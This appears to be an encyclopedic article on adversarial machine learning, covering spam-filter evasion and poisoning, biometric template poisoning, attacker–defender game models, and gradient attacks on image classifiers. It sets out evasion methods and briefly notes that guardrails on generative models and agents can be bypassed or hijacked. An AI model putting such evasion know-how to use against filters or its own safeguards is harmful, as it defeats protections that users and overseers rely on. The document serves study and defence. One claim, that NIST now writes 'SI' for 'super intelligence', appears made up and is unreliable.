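# Adversarial machine learning: finding the weaknesses of classifiers before attackers use them

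## What changes when someone wants a classifier to fail

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack computer systems that learn from data and how to defend them. These systems include spam filters, malware scanners, face-recognition locks and, more recently, chatbots and AI agents. In each case, someone can benefit from the system's mistakes, and can study the system and alter its inputs. Researchers therefore spend much of their time looking for inputs that make a system fail, so that its designers can reduce the weakness before an attacker finds it.

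Adversarial machine learning grew out of spam filtering. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces its beginnings to 2004, a decade before attacks on image-recognition networks made it widely known. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reserves the term for attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of learning systems. That excludes ordinary errors, such as a spam filter blocking a legitimate invitation, and conventional hacking, such as breaking into the server that runs the filter.

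### What a test score measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. The designer collects examples x₁ to xₙ, labels each with its correct category y, and turns each into a list of numbers, its features. In a simple spam filter, one feature might be 1 if the word "cheap" is in the message and 0 otherwise. A training program, rather than a person, then sets the classifier's rules by adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters w, until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible.

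That fit has an exact definition. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to every answer, small for a right answer and large for a confidently wrong one. Training looks for the w that makes the average penalty smallest:

(1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂; w), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ) ]

Here f(x; w) is the classifier's output for input x with parameters w. Designers typically add a term that penalises needlessly complex solutions.

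A classifier can reach a low average error on its training data by memorising the examples, so designers hold back some labelled examples as test data and measure accuracy on those. Cross-validation repeats the split several times and averages the results. All such methods rely on the stationarity assumption, which is that the inputs arriving once the system is in service follow the same probability distribution as the data the designer collected. If that holds, a filter that misclassifies 2% of the test data will misclassify about 2% of next month's mail.

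An opponent breaks the assumption. Suppose a filter lets through 2 of every 100 spam messages. A spammer can find out which ones get through by mailing trial messages to their own account, and then send only those. The filter's error rate on this spammer's mail is now 100%, even though the designer ran the test correctly and the filter has not changed. The average in the formula weights each kind of input by how often it appeared in the collected data. Someone who studies the system before choosing inputs can change those weights by sending only the kinds it gets wrong. The spammer can also write new messages that are unlike anything in the data.

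In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) argued that designers cannot measure security with the classical methods. They distinguished attacks from ordinary drift, in which people's language and habits change without anyone meaning harm. A designer dealing with drift mainly wants to know how quickly a classifier recovers after the change, while one facing an opponent wants to know before release which attacks matter most. This difference can affect which classifier a designer should choose. In the 2014 experiments, spam filters with nearly equal test scores performed differently once the researchers simulated an attack.

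### The adversary model

If future inputs depend on an attacker, a useful test needs a description of that attacker. Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed describing what the attacker wants, knows and can change. If the attacker acts rationally, the attack follows from these three things.

The attacker's goal has to be something the designer can measure. For example, a spammer may want to maximise the share of spam that gets through, or a thief may want to reconstruct one person's fingerprint from a login system's responses in as few attempts as possible.

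An attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the parameters and feedback from the running system, such as how it classifies a trial message. In a white-box attack the attacker can see the parameters, and in a black-box attack only the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows a neural network's architecture but not its parameter values. Biggio and Roli doubt that a black-box attacker starts with no knowledge. Anyone attacking a classifier of animal photographs knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals. That may be enough for a transfer attack, in which the attacker collects similar pictures, trains a substitute model on them, develops an attack on the substitute and then uses it on the real target.

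An attacker's capability covers which data they can alter, how many samples, which features and by how much. The perturbation set is the set of changes the designer allows the attacker in a test. The task also limits which changes are possible. For example, a malware author can add code that never runs, but cannot remove the code that does the damage. These limits apply in problem space, where the attacker changes the actual file. The classifier works in feature space, where it receives only numbers computed from the file, and an easy change to those numbers may not correspond to any working program.

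The attacker's choice is then an optimisation problem. Φ(x) is the perturbation set around an input x, and G(x′) is the attacker's estimate, given what they know, of how well x′ serves their goal. The attacker picks the x′ in Φ(x) that maximises G(x′). By assuming that the attacker is rational, the designer avoids having to guess their habits. The assumption is questionable, because a real attacker may stop at the first thing that works.

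*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes a scenario in which someone attacks a face-verification system. The system stored one template per user, the average of five photographs, and compared each new face with it. To keep up as users' faces changed, it also updated the template with any new image that matched closely enough. The attacker could only hold fake faces up to the camera, and wanted to log in as the victim with their own undisguised face after submitting as few fakes as possible. In the white-box version, the attacker knew the template, the algorithms and the thresholds. In a more realistic version, they had only a similar photograph of the victim, perhaps from a social network.

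The best strategy was a sequence of images that moved the template step by step from the victim's face towards the attacker's. About halfway through, the attacker already had a high chance of getting in. As the template changed, the victim failed to log in more often. The white-box attacker needed fewer images. Roli and colleagues showed that the weakness exists, but they gave results for only one attacker and victim, so it is unclear how many pairs of faces the attack would work for.

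To turn such an attack into a test score, Biggio and colleagues split the data for each class y (spam, say) into a part the attacker has altered and a part left alone:

p(x | y) = p(attacked | y) · p(x | y, attacked) + p(untouched | y) · p(x | y, untouched)

The untouched part keeps the distribution of the original data, so the designer keeps the old assumption where it is still reasonable. The attacked part often has no formula, so the designer generates attack samples with the strategy just described and draws from those. The designer then tests the classifier as usual, repeating the test with more changes allowed to the attacker each time. This gives a curve of performance against attack strength. Biggio and Roli illustrate its use with two hypothetical classifiers. The one that scores better without an attack loses accuracy faster as the attack grows, so a designer who expects attacks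 may sensibly prefer the other.

### Kinds of attack

The vocabulary for attacks comes from a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, and its later extensions. This vocabulary classifies attacks in three ways.

One way to classify attacks is by the attacker's influence. A causative attack interferes with what the system learns, while an exploratory attack targets the trained system without affecting its learning. Most researchers now use "poisoning" for attacks that alter training data and "evasion" for attacks that alter the inputs to a trained model. An input altered so that the model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example.

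Attacks also differ in the harm they cause. An integrity violation gets something harmful accepted as legitimate while the system otherwise runs normally. An availability violation causes so many errors or delays that legitimate users can no longer rely on the system. A privacy violation extracts confidential information from the system.

Finally, an attack may be targeted, meaning it is aimed at a few particular samples or one user, or indiscriminate, meaning it is aimed at any sample. Some image-recognition researchers instead use "targeted" for an attack that forces one particular wrong label. Biggio and Roli distinguish the two by calling the choice of wrong label "error specificity".

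The face-template attack was therefore a targeted poisoning attack on integrity that damaged availability as a side effect. Vassilev and colleagues group the main attacks on classifiers and other predictive systems by harm and stage, roughly as follows.

| Harm | While the model is training | While the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Poisoned data that make the model misjudge chosen inputs, or any input carrying a hidden trigger (a "backdoor") | Evasion with adversarial examples |
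| Availability | Poisoned data that degrade the model's answers in general | Inputs that make the model use excessive time and energy |
| Privacy | Not covered by the taxonomy | Queries that reveal training data, show whether a given record was among them, or expose details of the model |

### Reacting and anticipating

Roli and colleagues describe reactive security, the usual contest between attacker and designer, as a loop of four steps. The attacker analyses the system, for example a filter that blocks messages containing "cheap". The attacker then devises a way round it, such as writing "che4p". The designer collects the messages that got through and works out what happened. The designer then retrains the filter, so that "che4p" counts as a sign of spam, or adds new features, and the attacker begins again.

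Image spam went through more than one cycle of attack and response. From 2005, spammers put their text inside attached pictures, where text filters could not read it. Companies and researchers responded with signatures of known spam pictures and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures to defeat both methods, and researchers moved on to classifiers trained on the pictures' visual features. Image spam later declined. Roli and colleagues leave open whether the filters caused the decline, because the pictures may have become too expensive to make and send.

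If designers only react to attacks, every new attack works until someone notices it. In the proactive loop, the designer plays both attacker and defender before release. The designer models the adversary, simulates the attack that the model implies, and measures the damage. If the damage is serious, the designer develops a countermeasure and repeats the procedure on the changed system, since the change may have opened a new weakness. Biggio and colleagues call this a "what-if" analysis. It finds weaknesses and may suggest remedies, but they treat the design of secure classifiers as a separate, open problem.

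Anyone simulating an attack must decide how much the attacker knows. Engineers sometimes protect a system by hiding how it works, which is called security by obscurity. Security by design instead requires the defence to hold even if the attacker learns the details. Cryptographers have long followed this rule, which they call Kerckhoffs's principle. The rule allows secrets, but only if the designer has good reason to believe that each one will stay secret. Researchers often assume that the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm.

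A white-box test assumes the attacker knows everything about the classifier, and gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance under the simulated attack. Real performance can still fall below that bound if the designer allowed the attacker too few changes, or missed a stronger attack within the changes allowed. A test that assumes the attacker has limited knowledge is more realistic for many systems, but its result holds only while real attackers know no more than the test assumed.

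The founders of this approach made modest claims for it. Biggio and colleagues wrote that anticipating attacks typically slows each round of the contest, because the attacker needs more time, skill and money to find the next weakness. The system then stays useful for longer, with less supervision. Roli and colleagues noted that a simulation does not account for features of the adversary that the designer does not know about or that change later, and recommended simulation as a complement to the reactive loop. It is plausible that anticipation makes attacks harder, but how long it delays them will depend on the system and on how much the attacker has to gain.

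Later work on language models has mostly supported the modest version. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. They still recommend testing before release, because it can close off many routes and make an attack take more effort than would-be attackers are willing or able to put in. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, went further, adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement, to argue that no set of guardrails can hold against all adversarial prompts. NIST (2026) presented a proof along these lines in June to support continuous monitoring and updating. In the older vocabulary, designers need to keep the reactive loop running however well they have prepared.

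Robust training aims to keep a model accurate on a set of changed inputs, random or worst-case, that the designer fixes in advance. In a proactive security test, the designer instead works out what a particular attacker would do, which may involve inputs outside that set.

### The official vocabulary

NIST has been trying to settle the field's terms since Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) drafted *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. It replaced that draft with a new one in 2023. The March 2025 edition, which is voluntary guidance, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it still resembles the 2014 adversary model. It covers capabilities in more detail, distinguishing attackers who can only send queries from those who control the training data, its labels, the inputs in use,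 or the model's parameters or source code.

The 2025 edition adds misuse to the list of harms for generative systems, which produce text or images. In misuse, an attacker gets around the developer's restrictions to obtain output that could hurt other people. The edition has only a short section on agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions with software tools. In that section, Vassilev and colleagues warned that an attacker who hijacks an agent could use it to run code or steal data, and judged that security research on agents was still at an early stage.

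A draft successor by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) appeared on November 9, 2026. It focuses on attacks on agents, builds on the earlier series and keeps that series' arrangement by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. NIST (2026) also announced a separate index of attacks on agents, and now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI". NIST is taking comments on the draft until December 18, 2026, so the terms for attacks on agents may still change.

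## Simulated attacks on spam filters

In January 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source spam filter POPFile, described two attacks on it at a conference at MIT. POPFile was a naive Bayes filter, the most popular design at the time. Such a filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and uses the logarithm of the ratio as the word's weight. The weight is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a new message and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold. It is called "naive" because it treats every word as separate evidence, although words tend to occur together.

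*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports two attacks on a spam filter. The first padded a short spam message with random words, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. The second also used feedback from a web bug in each message, a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches when it displays the message. The fetch showed the attacker that the message had arrived, and a second Bayesian filter, run by the attacker, then learned from the random words in it. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this method had produced a small set of words that could get a spam through.

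The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In an online discussion that February, *spam classification breaker*, one participant guessed that Graham-Cumming had been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel, which would make both words typical of that one inbox. The programmer Paul Graham, an early champion of Bayesian filtering, had predicted in 2002 that spammers would need such words and would have no way of finding them. The experiment supported the first claim but showed that a spammer who gets feedback can find the words. The attack was still a poor way to sell anything, because gaining access to one inbox took ten thousand messages, and the attack fails if the mail program does not load remote images.

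By January 2004, when Graham-Cumming described the POPFile attacks, spammers had been evading learning filters for at least a year. Graham-Cumming (2003), in *The Spammer's Compendium*, said in January 2003 that spammers seemed to have noticed programs like POPFile and begun to respond. One trick was to misspell words, and Computerworld's *Uh-oh* lists examples that Graham-Cumming gave at MIT, such as "V1agra" and "V i a g r a". Another was the good-word attack, which adds words typical of legitimate mail or, in cruder versions, random words. On January 12, 2004, vogt (2004), in *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, reported that messages with two lines of advertising and 20 lines of random words had passed "cleanly through the bayesian filters". The filters had given the messages a 70% probability of being spam, too low to block them, and vogt expected some retraining to solve the problem.

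### Which words work

Researchers soon measured how many extra words a spammer must add to get a message past a filter. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, by Wittel and Wu, tested thousands of padded variants of one short spam message. The filter CRM114 caught every variant. SpamBayes accepted 943 of 1,000 variants as legitimate when they were padded with 100 common English words. When the 100 words were drawn at random from a dictionary, it accepted none, although it was unsure about most of them. The results come from a single spam message, and critics objected that the test emails had very little header information, which most filters use heavily.

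In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* reported a larger test, using 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are set to predict the labels as well as possible. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to the filters, probably because so many spammers were already doing this.

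The best method for a spammer without feedback was to choose words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam. Lowd and Meek estimated that 112 such words, taken from news articles, would get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter. Against the maximum entropy filter, the best source was old internet discussion posts, and 149 words were enough. The best source for each filter was the worst for the other, so a spammer who guessed wrong would need 257 or 735 words. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 30 words against either filter.

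In ordinary testing, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes did. But its weights were more extreme: its most negative feature alone provided 63% of the score reduction needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter was therefore more vulnerable, despite its greater accuracy, if an attacker could find the words that lowered its spam score most. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining weakened the attacks, especially when recent messages were given more weight.

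### Costs on both sides

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, August 2004) presented the first formal theory of the contest between spam filters and spammers, treating it as a game in which each side has gains and costs.

The filter's utility rises with correct decisions and falls with wrong ones. In the experiments, the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting a spam through. Measuring a feature may also lower the filter's utility. This reduction is negligible for email but would matter in counter-terrorism, for example, where collecting information takes staff and equipment. The spammer's utility rises when a spam passes and falls with each change to it, because changes take effort or make the message a worse advertisement. In the simplest version, a delivered spam was worth 20 units and each added word subtracted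 one, so the spammer would add about 20 words at most.

Ideally one would solve for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone. Dalvi and colleagues judged this too expensive to compute in general, and worked out one move at a time instead. The filter moves first and learns from ordinary mail, as if nobody will tamper with it. The spammer, who knows every weight, then looks for the cheapest disguise for each blocked message:

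minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in score ≥ gap

The gap is the amount by which the message's score exceeds the threshold. If the cheapest disguise costs more than a delivered message would earn, the spammer leaves the message unchanged. When changes differ in cost, finding the cheapest disguise is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the weights, which allows a fast approximate solution.

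Then the filter replies. The spammer cannot alter legitimate mail, so the filter only has to correct its estimate of how likely each message x′ is if it is spam:

P_new(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

This correction makes some innocent-looking messages suspicious because they are the easiest disguise for some likely spam. It also clears some messages that the old filter would have blocked but that a spammer could easily have disguised. A rational spammer would not have sent these undisguised, so they are probably legitimate.

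Dalvi and colleagues simulated attacks on a spam filter using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. Once the spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed all 481. The corrected filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two legitimate messages. In a harder version, where the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the corrected filter missed 164.

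These figures are for a filter facing the kind of spammer it was designed to counter. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer did not anticipate the filter's response. Dalvi and colleagues also briefly tested repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer trained an ordinary naive Bayes model on the latest filter's decisions and attacked that model, and the filter responded. The corrected filter kept its advantage over the ordinary one, but its results kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them. Once they disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

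### How many test messages reveal a weak point

The spammer in this game knows the filter's weights, an assumption that Lowd and Meek (2005) called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. Their attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and looks for a message that gets through while staying as close as possible to the ideal sales pitch. This is easier than reconstructing the whole filter, because the spammer doesn't need most of the weights.

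Lowd and Meek proved results for linear filters, such as naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. Suppose first that the features are continuous. The attacker changes the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the filter's decision flips. This produces two messages on opposite sides of the boundary, differing in one feature. After moving closer to the boundary, the attacker varies each of the other features until the decision flips again, which reveals that feature's relative weight. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The attacker can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost with a polynomial number of test messages, meaning the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

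Many spam filters record only whether a word is present. For these filters, even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the decision is NP-hard. The attacker can still find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker. The attacker starts from the accepted message and treats each difference from the ideal spam as a change. The attacker then undoes any change that isn't needed for the message to pass, and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still passes, until neither step is possible. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, it would contain a change that does more to get the message accepted than some pair of changes in the current message, so another replacement would still be possible.

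Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this method on the two kinds of Hotmail filter. The attacker did not know the filters' roughly 290,000 features and worked mainly from lists of English words. More than half of the successful attacks needed at most 17% more changes than the true minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack took about 25,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. A 23,000-word dictionary raised these figures to 261,000 and 119,000. In 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, the attacker never found a usable pair of messages to start from.

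An email provider might well notice 10,000 test messages to one account, but Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and wrote that an attacker with knowledge of email could succeed with significantly fewer. They did not establish how long what the attacker learns stays useful against a filter that is retrained often.

### The best attack on a linear filter

For a designer testing a filter, the attacker's best strategy is simple to compute. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i is in the message and 0 if it is not. The filter's score is

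g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the w's are the weights and b is a constant called the bias. The filter accepts the message if g(x) is below zero. The attacker may change at most k words and wants the lowest possible score.

An attacker can lower the score by inserting an absent word with a negative weight, which adds that weight to the score, or by misspelling a present word with a positive weight, which removes it. Either change to word i lowers the score by |wᵢ|, regardless of which other words are changed. If the attacker can make at most k changes, the best attack is therefore to make the helpful ones in order of |wᵢ|, largest first, until reaching that limit or running out of helpful changes.

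Take a filter with four words and a bias of −1. A spam message contains the first two words.

| Word | Weight | In the message? | Helpful change | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | Yes | Misspell it | −3 |
| 2 | +1.5 | Yes | Misspell it | −1.5 |
| 3 | −2 | No | Insert it | −2 |
| 4 | −1.5 | No | Insert it | −1.5 |

The message scores 3 + 1.5 − 1 = 3.5, so the filter blocks it. The best single change is to misspell word 1, which lowers the score to 0.5, but the message still counts as spam. The next best change is to insert word 3, which lowers the score to −1.5, and the message passes.

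If word 1 is the product's name, the spammer may be unwilling to change it. Inserting word 3 then lowers the score to 1.5, and either of the two remaining changes lowers it to exactly 0, which is not below the threshold. The spammer needs a third change to reach −1.5. A designer who leaves out such constraints will overestimate the attack's effectiveness.

Attackers need a different method for non-linear classifiers, because the effect of one change depends on the others. They typically follow the gradient, which is the rate at which the classifier's score responds to small changes in each input.

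### Tests on email, fingerprints and network traffic

Biggio and colleagues used the largest-weight-first attack in their 2014 paper to choose between eight linear spam filters. They trained the filters on the first 10,000 emails to arrive in TREC 2007, a public collection, and tested them on the next 10,000. Four filters used logistic regression, also called the maximum entropy method, and four used a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Within each group, the filters used 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. The score measured how much spam a filter caught at thresholds where it blocked no more than 10% of legitimate mail.

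Without an attack, the eight filters scored almost the same, but their scores fell at very different rates as the simulated spammer changed more words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength. The simulation therefore helped the designer choose a better filter without losing ordinary accuracy. Even that filter was not secure, because every filter's score reached zero after between 30 and 50 changes, at which point all the test spam passed. This was a white-box test, so a real spammer would probably need more changes.

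In a second experiment, Biggio and colleagues tested the common belief among designers that a login system checking both a fingerprint and a face is safer because an impostor would have to fake both. The system gave each check a similarity score and combined the two according to how likely that pair of scores was for a genuine user and for an impostor. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, it wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors. This rate rose to 10% with a perfect copy of the victim's face and to about 70% with a perfect copy of the fingerprint, because one convincing fake could outweigh a poor match on the other check. The researchers simulated these copies, without making physical fakes, by giving the impostor the score that the real user had obtained, and acknowledged that this may be too pessimistic. The test shows that an attacker does not always have to fake both, but the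 rates for real fakes could be much lower.

The third experiment was a poisoning attack on a network intrusion detector. The detector modeled normal traffic by how often each byte value occurred in a packet, and raised an alarm at anything unusual. An attacker can shuffle the bytes of an intrusion packet so that it does no harm but keeps the same byte counts. If the detector collects such packets as training data, it learns to treat the real intrusion as normal. Biggio and colleagues compared two values of a parameter, γ, that controls how closely the model follows individual training examples. The detector did slightly better on clean data with γ at 0.5. Once about 1% of the training data was poisoned, it did better with γ at 0.01, and its performance at that setting hardly changed until the poisoned share passed 30%. At the higher value, the model formed a separate peak around each training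 example, including the poisoned ones. The simulated attacker was strong because the poison matched the same intrusions that appeared in the test.

### When reacting is enough

Simulations like these cost money before anyone has attacked, and some of the attacks may never come. Poisoning of spam filters may be one example. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd showed that spam padded with common words could degrade a filter later trained on it. In one test, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%. In a 2006 article, Graham-Cumming tried flooding a filter with one-word spam messages to dilute its statistics. Getting 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered took 341,700 extra messages. Graham-Cumming concluded that such poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable", and still recommended more research so that defenders would find the working attacks first.

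Two years later, researchers showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) replied that this was very similar to the 2004 work and reported seeing no spammers use such attacks. This is one person's observation, although Mason, as a co-author of the 2004 study, had good reason to look for them.

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues made the strongest theoretical case that waiting for attacks can be reasonable. They agreed that chasing the latest attack is a bad strategy, but argued that a defender who learns from all past attacks can do nearly as well as one who plans ahead.

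The model represents an organisation's computers as a network of states joined by links. A state might be "the attacker controls the web server", and a link might be the step from there to the database. The attacker collects a reward for each state reached. The defender divides a fixed budget B among the links. If the defender spends d on a link, an attacker who uses that link pays d/w, where w measures how hard the link is to defend. In each round the defender allocates the budget, the attacker sees the allocation and chooses a route, and the defender then learns which route the attacker took.

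The reactive defender starts out knowing nothing about the network. After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget to the links that the attacker used, on the basis of a running count of all attacks so far. Suppose there are E links and T rounds, and m is the average of 1/w over the links. Barth and colleagues proved that the attacker's average profit per round exceeds the profit against any fixed division of the budget by at most

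B × √(ln E / 2T) + B × (ln E + m) / T

Both terms shrink towards zero with more rounds. With 100 links and m equal to 1, the limit is about 5% of the budget after 1,000 attacks. After ten attacks it is larger than the whole budget, so the theorem guarantees nothing yet. A second theorem gives a similar result for attackers who care about the ratio of reward to cost.

The result is stronger than it may appear, because the planner in the comparison knows the whole network and all the rewards, while real planners have to guess. Suppose there are 50 equally exposed targets and only one is worth attacking. A planner who doesn't know which must spread the budget evenly, and the attacker then earns 50 times the return that an informed defence would allow. A reactive defender learns from the attacks which target is valuable. However, Barth and colleagues also gave an example in which the best planner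 slightly outperforms every reactive strategy.

How the defender learns from past attacks matters. Dalvi and colleagues ran a repeated game in which they trained each new model only on the latest round, so the spammer could return to old words. Barth and colleagues advised defenders to consider all previous attacks but give older ones steadily less weight. This is compatible with Lowd and Meek's finding that giving recent messages extra weight during retraining helped.

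The theorem assumes that the defender can survive each attack. This is reasonable for spam, where a missed message is a nuisance and the next one arrives within minutes, but much less so for a fingerprint lock if a single break-in could be ruinous. Barth and colleagues accepted that reactive defence is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender gets no next round to apply what it learned. The defender must also be able to move the budget without penalty, which is realistic when it only has to retrain a filter but not when it has to replace every fingerprint reader in a building.

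Another assumption is that the defender sees every attack. Email users can report spam that reaches their inboxes, but a poisoned intrusion detector may raise no alarm, so its operator has no sign of the attack to learn from. The more readily the detector retrains on recent traffic, the easier it is to poison.

The attacker's costs must also rise in proportion to the defender's spending. Barth and colleagues defended this assumption as reasonable from the view of a manager who funds many small repairs, but conceded that a single repair works more like a step. A classifier's threshold is also a step. In the four-word example, the spammer's message gets past the filter only after the second change.

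The planner in the theorem chooses a defence once and keeps it or, in an extension, revises it a fixed number of times. The theorem does not cover a designer who simulates attacks before release and keeps learning from real ones afterwards.

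## Adversarial examples and robust training for image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person hardly notices. They were studying what neural networks learn rather than security. In particular, they wanted to know whether a network that recognises a picture will also recognise one that looks the same, as most researchers then assumed.

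A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixel values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified image x, chose a wrong label t, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

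minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to: f(x + r) = t, and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1

The size of the change, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Finding the smallest change that makes the network assign the label t is hard to do exactly. The researchers instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label t, and varied the weighting until they found a small change that worked.

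They found an adversarial example for every network and image they tried. They altered a range of pictures so that AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, labelled them all "ostrich". On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, typical changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits nearly unreadable, but about half of them still got the right label.

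Some of the altered images also fooled other networks. Images altered to fool one digit classifier caused errors on a smaller one in 20.3% of cases, while somewhat larger random noise caused none. Images made for the smaller classifier fooled the larger one in only 6.6% of cases. Some images fooled both of two networks trained on separate halves of the data, so hiding a model's parameters would not fully protect it.

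### Why many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation and a much faster attack based on it. The argument begins with a linear classifier, like the spam filters described earlier. Unlike the spammer, who could change only a few words but could change them completely, the image attacker may change every input by up to a small amount ε.

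Changing input i by ηᵢ changes the score by wᵢηᵢ. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. In symbols, η = ε · sign(w). Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the score rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.5 and a change of 0.01 to each input, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. That would take a score of −3 to +2, although no input has moved by more than 0.01.

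Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.5 in size and the attacker picks the sign of each change by tossing a coin, the typical shift is only about 0.16. This is why networks can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a much smaller computed change. The shift from a computed change also grows with the number of inputs if the weights do not shrink to compensate, and images have many inputs.

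A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss changes almost linearly. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ₓℓ, can therefore take the place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; w), y))

In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes the loss for the correct label y, works backwards through the layers to get the loss gradient for each pixel, and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one gradient computation, whereas the original method needed a full optimisation for each image.

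Goodfellow and colleagues made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits with ε at 0.25, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read digits altered this much, because the originals are almost purely black and white. For one photograph, the label changed with an ε of just 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

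Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Later measurements are mixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved gradually from original images to their adversarial versions and found that the network's score for the wrong label rose in nearly a straight line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, reported that the network's output bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one, and rejected the linear explanation on that basis. Both findings can hold, since an output that bends slightly many times may still follow a roughly straight line, and the attack needs only that overall trend.

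### Repeated steps and smallest changes

A single large step can miss, because the gradient may change along the way. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues therefore took several smaller steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a version called projected gradient descent:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₖ; w), y)) )

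The attacker starts from a random point within ε of the original image, computes the gradient there, and moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. The attacker repeats the gradient step and projection a fixed number of times.

On small colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to ε = 8 and took seven steps of size α = 2 during training. A pixel that began at 100 could end anywhere between 92 and 108. Four steps in one direction from the original value would reach the limit, leaving three steps to reverse direction if the gradient changes sign.

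To see whether this attack was missing much, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all close together, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much worse changes. This evidence covers only gradient-based attacks, and an attacker can use other methods.

Projected gradient descent looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t:

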